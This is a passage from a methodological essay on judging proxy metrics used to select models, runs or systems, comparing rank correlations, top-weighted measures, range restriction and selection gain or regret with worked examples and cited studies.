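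Ties on the true score need separate treatment, and the rule of Deutsch and colleagues suits a different purpose. They illustrate it with six items whose true scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and a second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Tau-b is about the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Their accuracy measure is 0.93 for the first metric, which scores the four tied items equally, and 0.60 for the second, which spreads them out. But the second metric never ranks a worse item above a better one, and it ranks the best item first, while the first metric puts the second-best item on top.

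Deutsch and colleagues want to reward a metric for recognising that two translations are equally good, which is useful to someone reading the scores. In their English–German data, 53% of the pairs had tied expert ratings, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Someone selecting a translation can choose either one from such a pair, so the pair provides no information about the proxy. The developer can drop pairs with tied true scores and give half credit for pairs tied only on the proxy.

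Counting correct ties also reduces the clarity that made accuracy attractive, because 50% is no longer the chance level. On the same data, a dummy metric that calls every pair a tie has an accuracy of 0.534, and the best real metric has 0.605.

Most learned metrics almost never give two translations the same score, so Deutsch and colleagues add a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a cutoff chosen to maximize accuracy. The cutoff worked fairly well when carried over between the 2021 and 2022 English–German data but poorly between the Chinese–English sets, where the share of ties rose from 23% to 41%.

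Ties can also remove data without anyone noticing. Researchers often compute tau separately for each source text and average the results, but tau-b is undefined if a metric gives every translation of a text the same score. In practice they leave those texts out. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding one metric's scores into a few buckets raised its average tau-b by a large margin, because it tied the translations that were hard to tell apart. MaTESe had a higher average tau-b than Metric-X, 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 texts, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296. A developer who averages tau over prompts should report how many prompts were left out.

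### Ranking 25 corpora with small models

Magnusson and colleagues applied pairwise accuracy to the choice of pretraining data on a scale that few developers could afford. They compared 25 data recipes built from web corpora such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb. Some recipes removed a source such as code or Reddit, some kept only the documents that a quality filter rated highest, and some mixed two corpora. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 3 random seeds per size. Training all 1,050 models took about 820,000 H100 hours.

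A recipe's true score was the average accuracy of its 1-billion-parameter models across ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds. The proxy was the same average for a smaller model. For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 recipes, the researchers checked whether the recipe that did better at the small size also did better at 1 billion parameters.

Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right (roughly 240 of 300), or a tau of 0.6. Training one takes about 2% of the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on the small models. For the same compute, an unfinished run of a larger model predicted about as well as a finished run of a smaller one.

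They also tested scaling laws, which fit a curve to results at several sizes and extrapolate it to the target size. In principle, this can show that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size can't. None of the eight versions they tried made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the small models. Even with results from every smaller size, the standard version's predictions missed the large models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. An error of that size can easily reverse the order of two recipes that are one point apart, though it doesn't matter when they are ten points apart. This supports the view that a developer should check the order directly instead of how close the predicted scores are.

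Predictability varied widely among the ten benchmarks, which the average does not show. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target models used. MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, also took little compute to predict. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, took much more. Predictions for SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, were unreliable at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves did better than chance. A developer who cares about one benchmark should therefore look up the pairwise accuracy for that benchmark.

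Changing the proxy helped in many cases. When small models all have near-chance accuracy, the average probability they give to the correct answer still changes gradually and can show an improvement earlier. With continuous scores like this, several benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. On two code-writing tests, pairwise accuracy rose from about chance to 80%. But for models close to the target in compute, plain accuracy tended to predict better than the probability of the correct answer.

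Predictions for two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance with either proxy. The benchmarks became more than 80% predictable only when Magnusson and colleagues also scored the large models by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. This replaces the true score with one that is easier to predict, and they leave open whether the change is justified. A developer who wants a model that solves problems has little use for a proxy that predicts something else.

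The 80% figure may not generalize. Many recipes are variants of one another, and each appears in 24 pairs, so the 300 comparisons contain much less information than 300 independent ones. All the large models have about 1 billion parameters and the same ratio of training text to parameters. The figure also doesn't show where the roughly 60 errors fall. They could all be between practically equal recipes, or they could include ranking a mediocre recipe above the best one. Still, the figure has become a convenient reference point. Patel and colleagues reused the 25 recipes and the same measure to test proxies that need no benchmark questions, including some computed on models of 4 million parameters, which take about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute.

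### Small gaps and large gaps

Pairwise accuracy gives every pair equal weight, whether the two candidates differ by a tenth of a point or by forty points. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal runs sacrifices almost no true score, so the number of wrong pairs can be a poor guide to how much the errors matter.

According to Thompson and colleagues, WMT judged translation metrics by Spearman's rho from 2007 to 2013. The organisers then moved to Pearson's correlation, partly because rho ignored whether two misordered systems were close or far apart in quality. In 2021 they moved to pairwise accuracy, partly because Mathur and colleagues had found that outliers were a problem for Pearson's correlation. But pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between systems. Thompson and colleagues propose soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit according to how statistically certain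 each comparison is.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, still compare pairs of translations but use the sizes of the gaps between their scores. For every two translations of the same text, they take the difference in metric score and the difference in human score, then compute a single Pearson correlation over all these differences, which they call Pairwise Difference Pearson. Misordering two translations of nearly equal quality lowers the correlation much less than misordering two that are far apart.

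DiIanni and Deutsch compared the pairwise-difference correlation with the tie-aware accuracy, which Deutsch had also helped to develop. One test used a dummy metric that scores a translation without seeing the original text, so it can detect clumsy language but can't check the meaning. On English–German data from 2024, the accuracy ranked this dummy 6th of 26 metrics, and the correlation ranked it 16th. Another test treated new rounds of human ratings as metrics, assuming that people should beat software. On English–German data from 2023, the correlation ranked the human ratings 1st and 2nd, and the accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th. On English–Spanish, however, the correlation ranked the dummy 7th, higher than the accuracy's 10th. DiIanni and Deutsch consider that result less reliable because so many translations had perfect scores.

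For a developer with a single pool of candidates, the new measure gives the same result as the old one. DiIanni and Deutsch prove that the Pearson correlation of all pairwise differences equals the ordinary Pearson correlation of the scores. The differences average zero because each pair appears once in each direction. Their variance and covariance are both twice those of the scores, so the factors of two cancel. The two measures differ only when there are many separate pools, such as many prompts with several responses each, because the new measure leaves out comparisons between responses to different prompts. DiIanni and Deutsch also introduced an outlier and found the new measure as sensitive to it as Pearson's correlation.

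A simpler remedy for a single pool is to report the average true gap in the pairs that the proxy misorders. This is 4.8 points for Proxy 1 and 16.9 for Proxy 2, against an average of 19.8 over all 45 pairs. Proxy 1's mistakes are therefore much less serious, as well as fewer. A proxy that misorders many pairs might still be usable if the average gap in those pairs is close to zero.

### Errors at the bottom

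A harder complaint to answer is that an error among the worst candidates counts as much as one among the best. Suppose a third proxy makes the same mistake as Proxy 1 at the other end of the ranking, putting the six best runs in the right order and reversing the four worst. Any measure that treats all ranks alike will give the two proxies the same score. Both get 39 of 45 pairs right, with a tau of 0.733 and a rho of 0.879. But the third proxy picks D, with a true score of 70, while Proxy 1 picks A, with 61.

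Bad candidates can also inflate the result. If the developer added ten broken runs to the table and Proxy 2 ranked them all at the bottom in the right order, it would still make 15 mistakes, but among 190 pairs instead of 45. Its pairwise accuracy would rise from 67% to 92% without any change in how it ranks the original ten.

One argument for comparing the whole order is that developers rarely know in advance which candidates they will have to choose among. They may use the same proxy to screen out failing runs early and choose between finalists later, or apply it to a new batch. Proxy 2 looks ideal for picking the best of these ten runs, but if the next batch contained only runs like E to J, a developer using it would pick the worst one. Checking only the top of the ranking would not reveal this problem, whereas the tau of 0.333 gives some warning of it.

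The strength of this reply depends on whether later pools resemble the one the developer measured. A team that keeps improving its recipes will see fewer runs like I and J over time, so the proxy's record on them will matter less. Some statisticians use top-weighted coefficients, which penalise errors near the top more heavily. Schneider and colleagues accept that agreement on the top few is a valid measure when the goal is to find the best models, and they report top-1 and top-3 agreement alongside tau.

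## The case for measuring agreement near the selection threshold

Developers need a proxy to choose between candidates that all look reasonable, since they can reject a diverged run without one. On this view, they should test the proxy only on those close comparisons, because easy ones inflate agreement measured over the whole population.

A mathematical result in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn from tables containing text, supports measuring agreement near the selection threshold. When two independent benchmarks rank the same models, the expected disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially as both benchmarks grow. In the limit, it depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. With enough data, every other pair is almost certain to be ranked correctly, so counting it adds very little.

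Researchers who evaluate search engines often treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) applies this rule to AI-generated judgments of which documents are relevant to a query, and reports tau values between 0.90 and 0.93. On one collection, it compares sixteen search systems, or 120 pairs. A ranking that reversed the order of the best four systems and got everything else right would have six discordant pairs and a tau of exactly 0.90, so it would pass. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but meeting the 0.9 threshold doesn't rule it out.

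### Three ways to restrict the comparison

Researchers narrow the comparison in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often involve many of the same candidates.

| Restriction | Decision it fits | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top candidates by proxy | Picking a winner from a shortlist that the proxy produced | Good candidates that the proxy scored too low |
| Top candidates by true score | Using the proxy on a later pool in which every candidate is strong | Bad candidates that the proxy scored too high |
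| Pairs with a small proxy gap | Deciding whether a small gain on the proxy is a real improvement | Errors where the proxy is wrong by a wide margin |

A developer can restrict the runs by proxy score before measuring any true scores, but can restrict them by true score only afterwards. Restricting by true score can also hide the most serious kind of mistake. Suppose Proxy 2 in the running example also gave its highest rank to an eleventh run with a true score of 20. Proxy 2's tau among the four runs with the highest true scores would still be 1, but a developer who picked its top-ranked run would get the worst of the eleven.

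Pairs with a small proxy gap can come from anywhere in the population. For Proxy 1, the only pairs at most 6 points apart are the six among A to D, and all six are in the wrong order. Raising the limit to 10 points adds five pairs from further down the ranking, all in the right order, which raises tau from -1 to -0.09. The limit should match the size of the gains the developer would act on.

For a developer who wants to keep a top fraction of candidates, only the pairs with one candidate on each side of the threshold matter, and none of these restrictions quite isolates those pairs. If the developer keeps four runs, Proxy 1 orders all 24 of those pairs correctly.

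### Measures that focus on the top

Precision at K is the share of the K candidates with the highest proxy scores that are also among the K best by true score. Random selection from N candidates gives K/N on average. Both proxies in the running example have a precision of 1 at K = 4, against 0.4 for chance. Precision suits a developer who uses all K selected candidates, but it ignores their order. Proxy 1 ranks its top four in the reverse of their true order (a tau of -1), so its precision at K = 1 is 0.

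Many developers use a proxy to draw up a shortlist, then measure the true score of everything on it and keep the best. For them, the useful number is the best true rank among the proxy's top K runs. With Proxy 1, that rank is 4th for a shortlist of one, 3rd for two, 2nd for three and 1st for four. A random shortlist of K runs out of N has an expected best rank of (N + 1)/(K + 1), which is 2.2 for four runs out of ten.

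Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, comes from search-engine evaluation. It adds up the true scores of the top K candidates, with less weight on lower positions. Týbl and Neumann (2025), in *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights*, recommend it for proxies and define it as

$$\text{nDCG}_K = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{2^{y_j}-1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

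Here $y_j$ is the true score of the candidate that the proxy ranks $j$th, and $Z$ is the sum for a perfect ranking. The power of two makes the result depend on the units of the true scores. Proxy 1 has an nDCG at 4 of 0.96 if the true scores are fractions such as 0.61, but 0.50 if they are percentages such as 61. In percentages, one extra point doubles a candidate's weight, so the measure depends mostly on where the proxy places the few best candidates. A developer should choose the units before comparing proxies.

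Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, propose a version of tau that covers the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. They call it AP correlation, after a search-engine measure called average precision:

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

For the candidate in position $i$ of the proxy's ranking, $C(i)$ counts the candidates above it that have a higher true score than it does. Dividing by $i-1$ gives the share of candidates above it that are correctly placed. The formula averages these shares and rescales the result to run from -1 to 1. One misplaced candidate above second place lowers that position's share from 1 to 0, while one above tenth place lowers that position's share by only 1/9.

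In Proxy 1's ranking, the shares for B, C and D are 0 and the other six are 1. The nine shares average 0.667, so the AP correlation is 0.333. In Proxy 2's ranking, the shares for C, B, A and J are 1, and the rest are 4/5, 4/6, 4/7, 4/8 and 4/9. These average 0.776, so the AP correlation is 0.552.

| Measure | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kendall's tau, all ten runs | 0.733 | 0.333 |
| AP correlation, all ten runs | 0.333 | 0.552 |
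| Tau within the proxy's top four | -1 | 1 |
| Precision at 4 | 1 | 1 |
| True rank of the top pick | 4th | 1st |
| nDCG at 4, scores as fractions | 0.96 | 1 |
| nDCG at 4, scores as percentages | 0.50 | 1 |

Proxy 2 is the better proxy by AP correlation, but Proxy 1 is better by Kendall's tau. Yilmaz and colleagues prove that the two coefficients are equal on average when errors are equally likely at every position, and that AP correlation is lower when errors are more likely near the top. A large gap between the coefficients therefore suggests where the errors are, though Yilmaz and colleagues warn that this does not hold for some unusual patterns of error.

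Sometimes a proxy agrees with the true score best at the top of the ranking. Vigna (2014) describes rankings that agree closely on the important items and order the rest almost arbitrarily, which lowers tau. A developer who looked only at tau would reject such a proxy even though it selects good items.

### Summaries half a point apart

The best-known test of metrics on close pairs comes from automatic summarization. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed summarization papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. But researchers had validated ROUGE on much easier comparisons, between systems often 5 or 10 points apart.

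In two data sets, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25, people rated 100 summaries from each system. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs less than 0.5 points apart, tau fell to 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. The tau for BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, fell from 0.77 over all SummEval pairs to 0.42 on the closest fifth.

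They also computed the proxy on the whole test set of 11,490 articles, as researchers do when they compare systems. Earlier studies had scored each system only on the summaries that people had rated. The change removed about 99% of the variance in the metric scores, so noise in the proxy explains little of the drop.

The small number of pairs is a bigger problem. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, and about 24 of them were within half a point on ROUGE-1. A tau of 0.08 means that roughly 13 of those 24 were in the right order, and BERTScore's 0.42 means roughly 17. Deutsch and his co-authors acknowledge that there may be too few pairs and too few human ratings for a definite conclusion. They also point out that a field can progress by following a metric like this. Many of the individual gains will be false, but systems should still improve on average.

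### Thousands of trained networks

Architecture search, which looks for good neural network designs automatically, avoids the shortage of paired proxy and true scores. Researchers have trained every network in some search spaces and published the results, so anyone can check a proxy against the whole population. For example, the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark has 15,625 networks.

Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, tested proxies that need no training, such as the size of a network's gradients before training starts. They computed tau and rho over all networks and again over the 5% with the highest true accuracy. On NAS-Bench-201 that 5% is about 780 networks, so the instability of small windows can't explain a large drop. The correlations fell sharply for nearly every proxy, including parameter count. The exception on that benchmark was Zen-score, but its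 correlation may already have been too low to fall much, since Týbl and Neumann measured a tau of only about 0.1 for it over the whole space.

A low correlation among the best networks didn't always mean a bad pick. The correlation fell within this group for both parameter count and gradient-based proxies, but the resulting picks differed in quality. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the network with the most parameters had an accuracy of 71.1%, against 73.5% for the best network available. Selecting by any of five gradient-based proxies led to a network with 60.0% accuracy.

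*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) examined a different shortcut, in which all candidates share the weights of one large network. In four of five search spaces, these estimates identified the worst 5% of networks more reliably than the best 5%. In the NAS-Bench-301 search space, ranking candidates by the shared network's loss instead of its accuracy raised tau from 0.381 to 0.512, which means that the share of pairs ordered correctly rose from 69% to 76%. Precision for the top 5% more than doubled, from 13.8% to 31.0%, where chance would give 5%.

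Changing the agreement measure can even reverse the order of two proxies. On a set of small images in 120 classes, Týbl and Neumann found that the proxy Jacov beat SynFlow on tau, 0.602 to 0.531, but lost on nDCG over the top 1,000 networks, 0.356 to 0.511.

In *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal when training models to predict a network's accuracy from its design. They trained a predictor on 1% of NAS-Bench-201 and had it rank the whole space. Training it to reproduce the full order gave a tau of 0.68, and the best network among its top ten had an average true rank of about 22. Putting extra weight on the best networks lowered tau slightly, to 0.65, but improved that average rank to about 4. With a simpler predictor, the extra weight worsened both measures, lowering tau from 0.66 to 0.43 and moving the best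 rank from about 23 to 113.

All these ranks are far better than the rank of about 1,420 expected by chance. The networks ranked 4th and 22nd out of 15,625 may have nearly the same accuracy. Only regret, the shortfall in true score from the best candidate, would show whether the difference in rank matters.

### Search engines

Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate the problem with data from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. To save labour, an organiser might have people judge only the first document that each system returns for each query. The proxy is a system's score under these few judgments, and the true score uses the full set. In the 1999 evaluation, tau between the two scores was 0.733 over all systems and 0.955 among the ten worst, but -0.378 among the ten best. In another test, with judgments based on the output of a single system, tau was 0.954, above the customary 0.9, but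 the system that came first under those judgments was really the 11th best.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes one way a proxy can fail specifically at the top of the ranking. In an older experiment, the researcher replaced human judgments by treating a random sample of the documents that the systems had returned as relevant. This favoured documents that many systems had found. The worst systems scored badly because they returned documents that no other system did. The best systems also scored badly, because they succeed partly by finding relevant documents that the others miss. Any proxy that rewards agreement with the majority may have this flaw.

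Language models can now judge relevance, and Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined a claim that they can do so without people. The tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.89 across 75 systems, but 0.51 among the top 20 by human judgment and 0.56 among the top 15. The system ranked first by automatic judgments would have ranked fifth by human ones.

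Another system ranked fifth with automatic judges and 28th with human judges, because its designers had built it to exploit the automatic judgments. The 0.51 covers only the top 20 systems by true score, so it excludes this one, even though this kind of error would hurt someone selecting on the proxy. Only 27 queries had human judgments, and the results had no error bars, so some of the disagreement at the top may be noise.

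A more recent result appears to contradict this one. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate lists of questions that a good report should answer, and check whether these lists rank systems the same way as human-written ones. Tau was 0.734 over 59 systems and 0.748 over the 12 that teams had marked as their highest priority. They chose this subset because a real user wouldn't know the true scores. But picking one system per team removes near-duplicates and may keep both strong and weak teams. The 12 systems could therefore be almost as spread out in quality as the 59, in which case there was little reason for tau to fall.

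### Range restriction

The main objection to all this evidence is that a correlation falls whenever the candidates become more alike, even if nothing is wrong with the proxy. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose that both scores are in units of their standard deviation and that the true score equals $r$ times the proxy plus random scatter with variance $1-r^2$. Keeping only candidates with high proxy scores reduces the spread of the proxy to a fraction $u$ of its former value. The slope and the scatter stay the same, so the scatter now accounts for more of the variation. The new correlation is

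$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, $u$, the ratio of the selected group's standard deviation to the full population's, is 0.60 for the top half, 0.47 for the top fifth and 0.41 for the top tenth.

| Correlation over all candidates | Top half by proxy | Top fifth | Top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
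| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

If a proxy's correlation with the true score is 0.8 overall, it should be about 0.48 among the candidates in the proxy's top tenth. A developer who found 0.48 there might conclude that the proxy works less well for good candidates, even though it works just as well for them as for the rest.

The formula gives a baseline for recognising a real failure. The developer computes $r$ over the whole population, divides the proxy's standard deviation in the restricted group by its overall standard deviation to get $u$, and compares $r'$ with the correlation observed in the group. For Proxy 1, $r$ is 0.98 and $u$ for the top four runs is 0.10, so the baseline is about 0.4, but the observed correlation is -0.97. Under this model, restriction can weaken a positive correlation but never reverse it, so the candidates' similarity doesn't explain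 the result. Chance still might, because a random ordering of four runs is exactly reversed one time in 24.

A similar calculation works for pairs with a small proxy gap. If two candidates differ by $d$ standard deviations on the proxy, the probability that the proxy orders them correctly is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{rd}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This changes how the ROUGE result looks. A tau of 0.73 on REALSumm corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.91. The systems there fell into three groups about 5 points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. With these values, a metric that worked equally well everywhere would order systems half a point apart correctly only about 58% of the time, and closer pairs less often. Tau on such pairs would be about 0.1, so the observed 0.0 is no evidence of a special weakness. It remains true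 that a half-point gain on ROUGE told researchers almost nothing.

The drop that Clarke and Dietz found is harder to explain by restriction alone. The formula also applies when systems are selected by true score, if $u$ is the spread of the true scores. With normal scores, an overall tau of 0.89 implies about 0.85 for the top 60 of 75 systems, and they measured 0.84. For the top 20 it implies between 0.75 and 0.8, but they measured 0.51. For restriction alone to produce 0.51, the spread of the top 20 would have to be less than a fifth of the full spread, whereas normal scores would give about half. That is possible, since a few very poor systems can greatly stretch the full spread. Anyone with the scores could check by computing $u$.

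Errors in the order of candidates also matter less when their scores are close. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated with their ranking on real changes (rho = 0.92), and both rankings had the same top five. One model fell from second on the benchmark to fifth on real changes, but the models ranked fourth to eighth there scored within 0.2 of one another.

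A low correlation near the threshold therefore needn't mean the proxy is defective, since range restriction can also cause it. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses the proxy to choose among ten finalists, with a correlation of 0.48 among them, will often pick the wrong one. If the observed correlation matches the range-restriction baseline, the developer can use the proxy to make the shortlist and obtain true scores to choose the winner. If it is far below the baseline, the proxy may be rewarding the wrong thing in strong candidates, and the developer should find out what.

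### One epoch of training

Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) faced this objection in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, which compares ways of finding good image augmentation programs. These programs alter training images so that a model learns from more varied examples. The methods included a brute-force search over 6,000 candidates and having language models write the programs. The proxy was a network's accuracy after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. They took up to ten of the highest-scoring programs from each search method and retrained a network with each for 20 epochs to get the true score.

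| Data set and network | Programs retrained | Rho | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN, ResNet | 41 | 0.756 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 43 | 0.470 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 42 | 0.024 | -0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 43 | -0.024 | -0.32 to 0.28 |

Because the proxy had selected these programs, their scores might have been too similar for a correlation to appear. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues compared the one-epoch scores of two different networks on the same 6,000 programs. Rho was 0.853 over all the programs and 0.816 over only those whose scores fell within the range of the retrained CIFAR-10 group. They conclude that range restriction alone is unlikely to explain the values near zero.

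The control is weaker than it looks, and the paper gives two reasons. It compares one epoch with one epoch, which is easier than comparing one epoch with twenty. The restriction also kept 5,548 of the 6,000 programs, whereas the retrained programs were concentrated near the top of the range. By the formula, a fall from 0.853 to 0.816 corresponds to a $u$ of about 0.86, a far milder restriction than selecting the top tenth, where $u$ is 0.41.

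By the formula, if the retrained programs were as similar to one another as those in a top tenth, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.8 would have a correlation of about 0.48 among them. That is well above the upper limits of the intervals for the two ResNet results near zero, which are 0.28 and 0.33. A proxy with an overall correlation of 0.5 would have a correlation of about 0.23, which both intervals include. The data therefore count against a strong proxy but not a moderate one. Shrestha and colleagues interpret their intervals the same way.

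They suggest settling the matter by retraining programs from across the range of one-epoch scores. Longer training might also improve the proxy. In the three ResNet settings, accuracy after ten epochs correlated with accuracy after twenty, with a rho between 0.83 and 0.92. Both accuracies came from the same training runs, though, so a separate ten-epoch test would probably agree less well.

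## The case for measuring the gain from selection

A developer who knows every candidate's true score can use the proxy to select a candidate, look up its true score, and compare that with the expected true score of a random pick. The argument for this is that it measures the outcome of selection directly, in units of the true score, while rank agreement, whether over the whole population or near the threshold, gives only indirect evidence of that outcome. Both can be calculated from the same table of scores.

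Replaying the selection also helps when low agreement is hard to interpret. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a proxy to choose two settings for a method that finds inputs on which a model is over- or underconfident. Higher rank agreement between proxy and true performance was associated with smaller losses from selecting on the proxy. Agreement was poor where all the settings performed about equally well, so a wrong choice there made little difference. A developer who saw only the low rank correlation might have rejected the proxy even though selecting on it did little harm.

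### Four measures of one selection

Let $y_{\text{pick}}$ be the true score of the proxy's pick, $\bar{y}$ the mean true score of the pool, and $y_{\max}$ the best true score in it. Then

$$\text{gain} = y_{\text{pick}} - \bar{y}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{pick}} - \bar{y}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}}, \qquad \text{regret} = y_{\max} - y_{\text{pick}}$$

Selection gain is the improvement over a random pick. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement that the proxy achieves, so it is 0% for a proxy no better than chance and 100% for one that selects the best candidate. Regret is how far the pick falls short of the best candidate. If the developer keeps several candidates, their mean true score replaces $y_{\text{pick}}$, and the mean true score of an equal number of the truly best candidates replaces $y_{\max}$.

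Top-1 accuracy is the share of selections in which the proxy picks the best candidate. Landesberg reports it alongside recovery, which was only 21% for a judge whose overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.47. *RACE* (2026), which selects checkpoints of robot controllers, uses a looser version called Hit@K, the share of runs in which the best checkpoint is among the K with the highest proxy scores.

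In the running example, with all ten runs available, the results are:

| | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run picked | A | D |
| True score | 61 | 70 |
| Selection gain | 10 | 19 |
| Recovery | 53% | 100% |
| Regret | 9 | 0 |

Proxy 1 orders 87% of pairs correctly and Proxy 2 only 67%, but a developer who uses Proxy 2 to pick one of these ten runs gains almost twice as much as one who uses Proxy 1.

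Wang and colleagues define top-k decision regret for a developer who can tune the large model on a shortlist of corpora. They tune the large model separately on each of the k corpora that the small models rank highest, then measure how far the best result falls short of the best that any corpus would have given. Proxy 1's top-k regret is 9 points for a shortlist of one, 4 for two, 2 for three and 0 for four. The first extra full-size run therefore reduces regret by 5 points, and the next two reduce it by 2 points each.

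### The comparison with a random pick

Regret alone doesn't show whether a proxy helps. Proxy 1's regret of 9 is less than half the average regret of a random pick, which is 19. If better scores among the other runs had raised the pool's mean to 61, the same pick could still have had a regret of 9, but it would have scored no better than a random pick does on average.

Putting regret on a scale from best to worst doesn't solve this. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* measures regret relative to the best and worst final configurations. On a scale where 0 is the best run and 1 the worst, Proxy 1's regret is 9/48, or 0.19. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a random pick averages 0.40. The scale also depends heavily on the single worst run. If J had scored 2 instead of 22, Proxy 1's regret would have fallen to 0.13 with the same pick. Recovery would have changed less,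 from 53% to 57%.

The comparison with chance is much older than machine learning. Richardson's *The Interpretation of a Test Validity Coefficient in Terms of Increased Efficiency* defined the value of a personnel test by how effective the selected group is compared with a group chosen by chance. A developer with a full table of true scores can compute this baseline without further evaluation. Developers who already use another rule, such as keeping the last checkpoint, should also subtract the true score of that rule's pick, since the proxy has to beat the rule to be worth adopting.

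### Replaying smaller pools

A developer with ten scored runs may later have to choose among only three or six. To estimate the gain for pools of $n$, they can draw $n$ of the scored runs at random without replacement, pick the one with the best proxy score, and record its true score. Averaging over a few thousand draws gives one point on a curve of gain against pool size.

When the proxy has no ties, a short formula gives the exact average. The run in position $k$ of the proxy's ranking is the pick if it is in the pool and the other $n-1$ runs all come from the $N-k$ ranked below it. The probability of that is

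$$p_k = \binom{N-k}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

and the expected true score of the pick is the sum of $p_k$ times the true score of the run in position $k$. For pools of two from ten runs, there are 45 possible pools. Proxy 1 picks A in 9 of them, B in 8, C in 7, and so on.

| Pool size | Proxy 1's pick | Proxy 2's pick | Best in pool | Recovery, Proxy 1 | Recovery, Proxy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
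| 1 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 60.3 | 55.3 | 60.9 | 93% | 43% |
| 3 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 88% | 70% |
| 4 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 82% | 86% |
| 5 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 75% | 95% |
| 6 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 69% | 99% |
| 7 | 62.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 64% | 100% |
| 8 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | 61.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 56% | 100% |
| 10 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 53% | 100% |

Proxy 1 is better for pools of two or three runs, and Proxy 2 is better for pools of four or more. A small pool often contains only one or none of the four best runs, so separating good runs from mediocre ones matters most, and Proxy 1 does that perfectly. When a pool contains several of the best four, as large pools nearly always do, Proxy 1 picks the worst of those. With Proxy 1, the developer would get a better run on average by choosing from four random runs than from all ten.

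In a pool of two, top-1 accuracy is the same as pairwise accuracy, and average regret is the share of misordered pairs times the average true gap in those pairs. Average regret is therefore 0.6 points for Proxy 1 (13.3% of 4.8) and 5.6 points for Proxy 2 (33.3% of 16.9). The developer can use pairwise accuracy to answer their question only for the smallest possible pool, and even there it leaves out the size of the gaps.

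An average can hide bad outcomes, but we can count them using the same replay. In pools of three, Proxy 1 picks a run below the overall mean of 51 in 3% of cases and Proxy 2 in 17%. A developer who can do only one full-size run may care more about that difference than about the averages.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, draw such curves for reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people should like them. They had 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts and an automatic check of whether each response was correct. For pools of 1 to 32 responses, they plotted how often the reward model's favourite was correct, next to the curve for perfect selection. The left end of each curve, a pool of one, is the random pick. (On a coding benchmark, many of the curves fell as the pool grew.)

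### What a correlation implies about the gain

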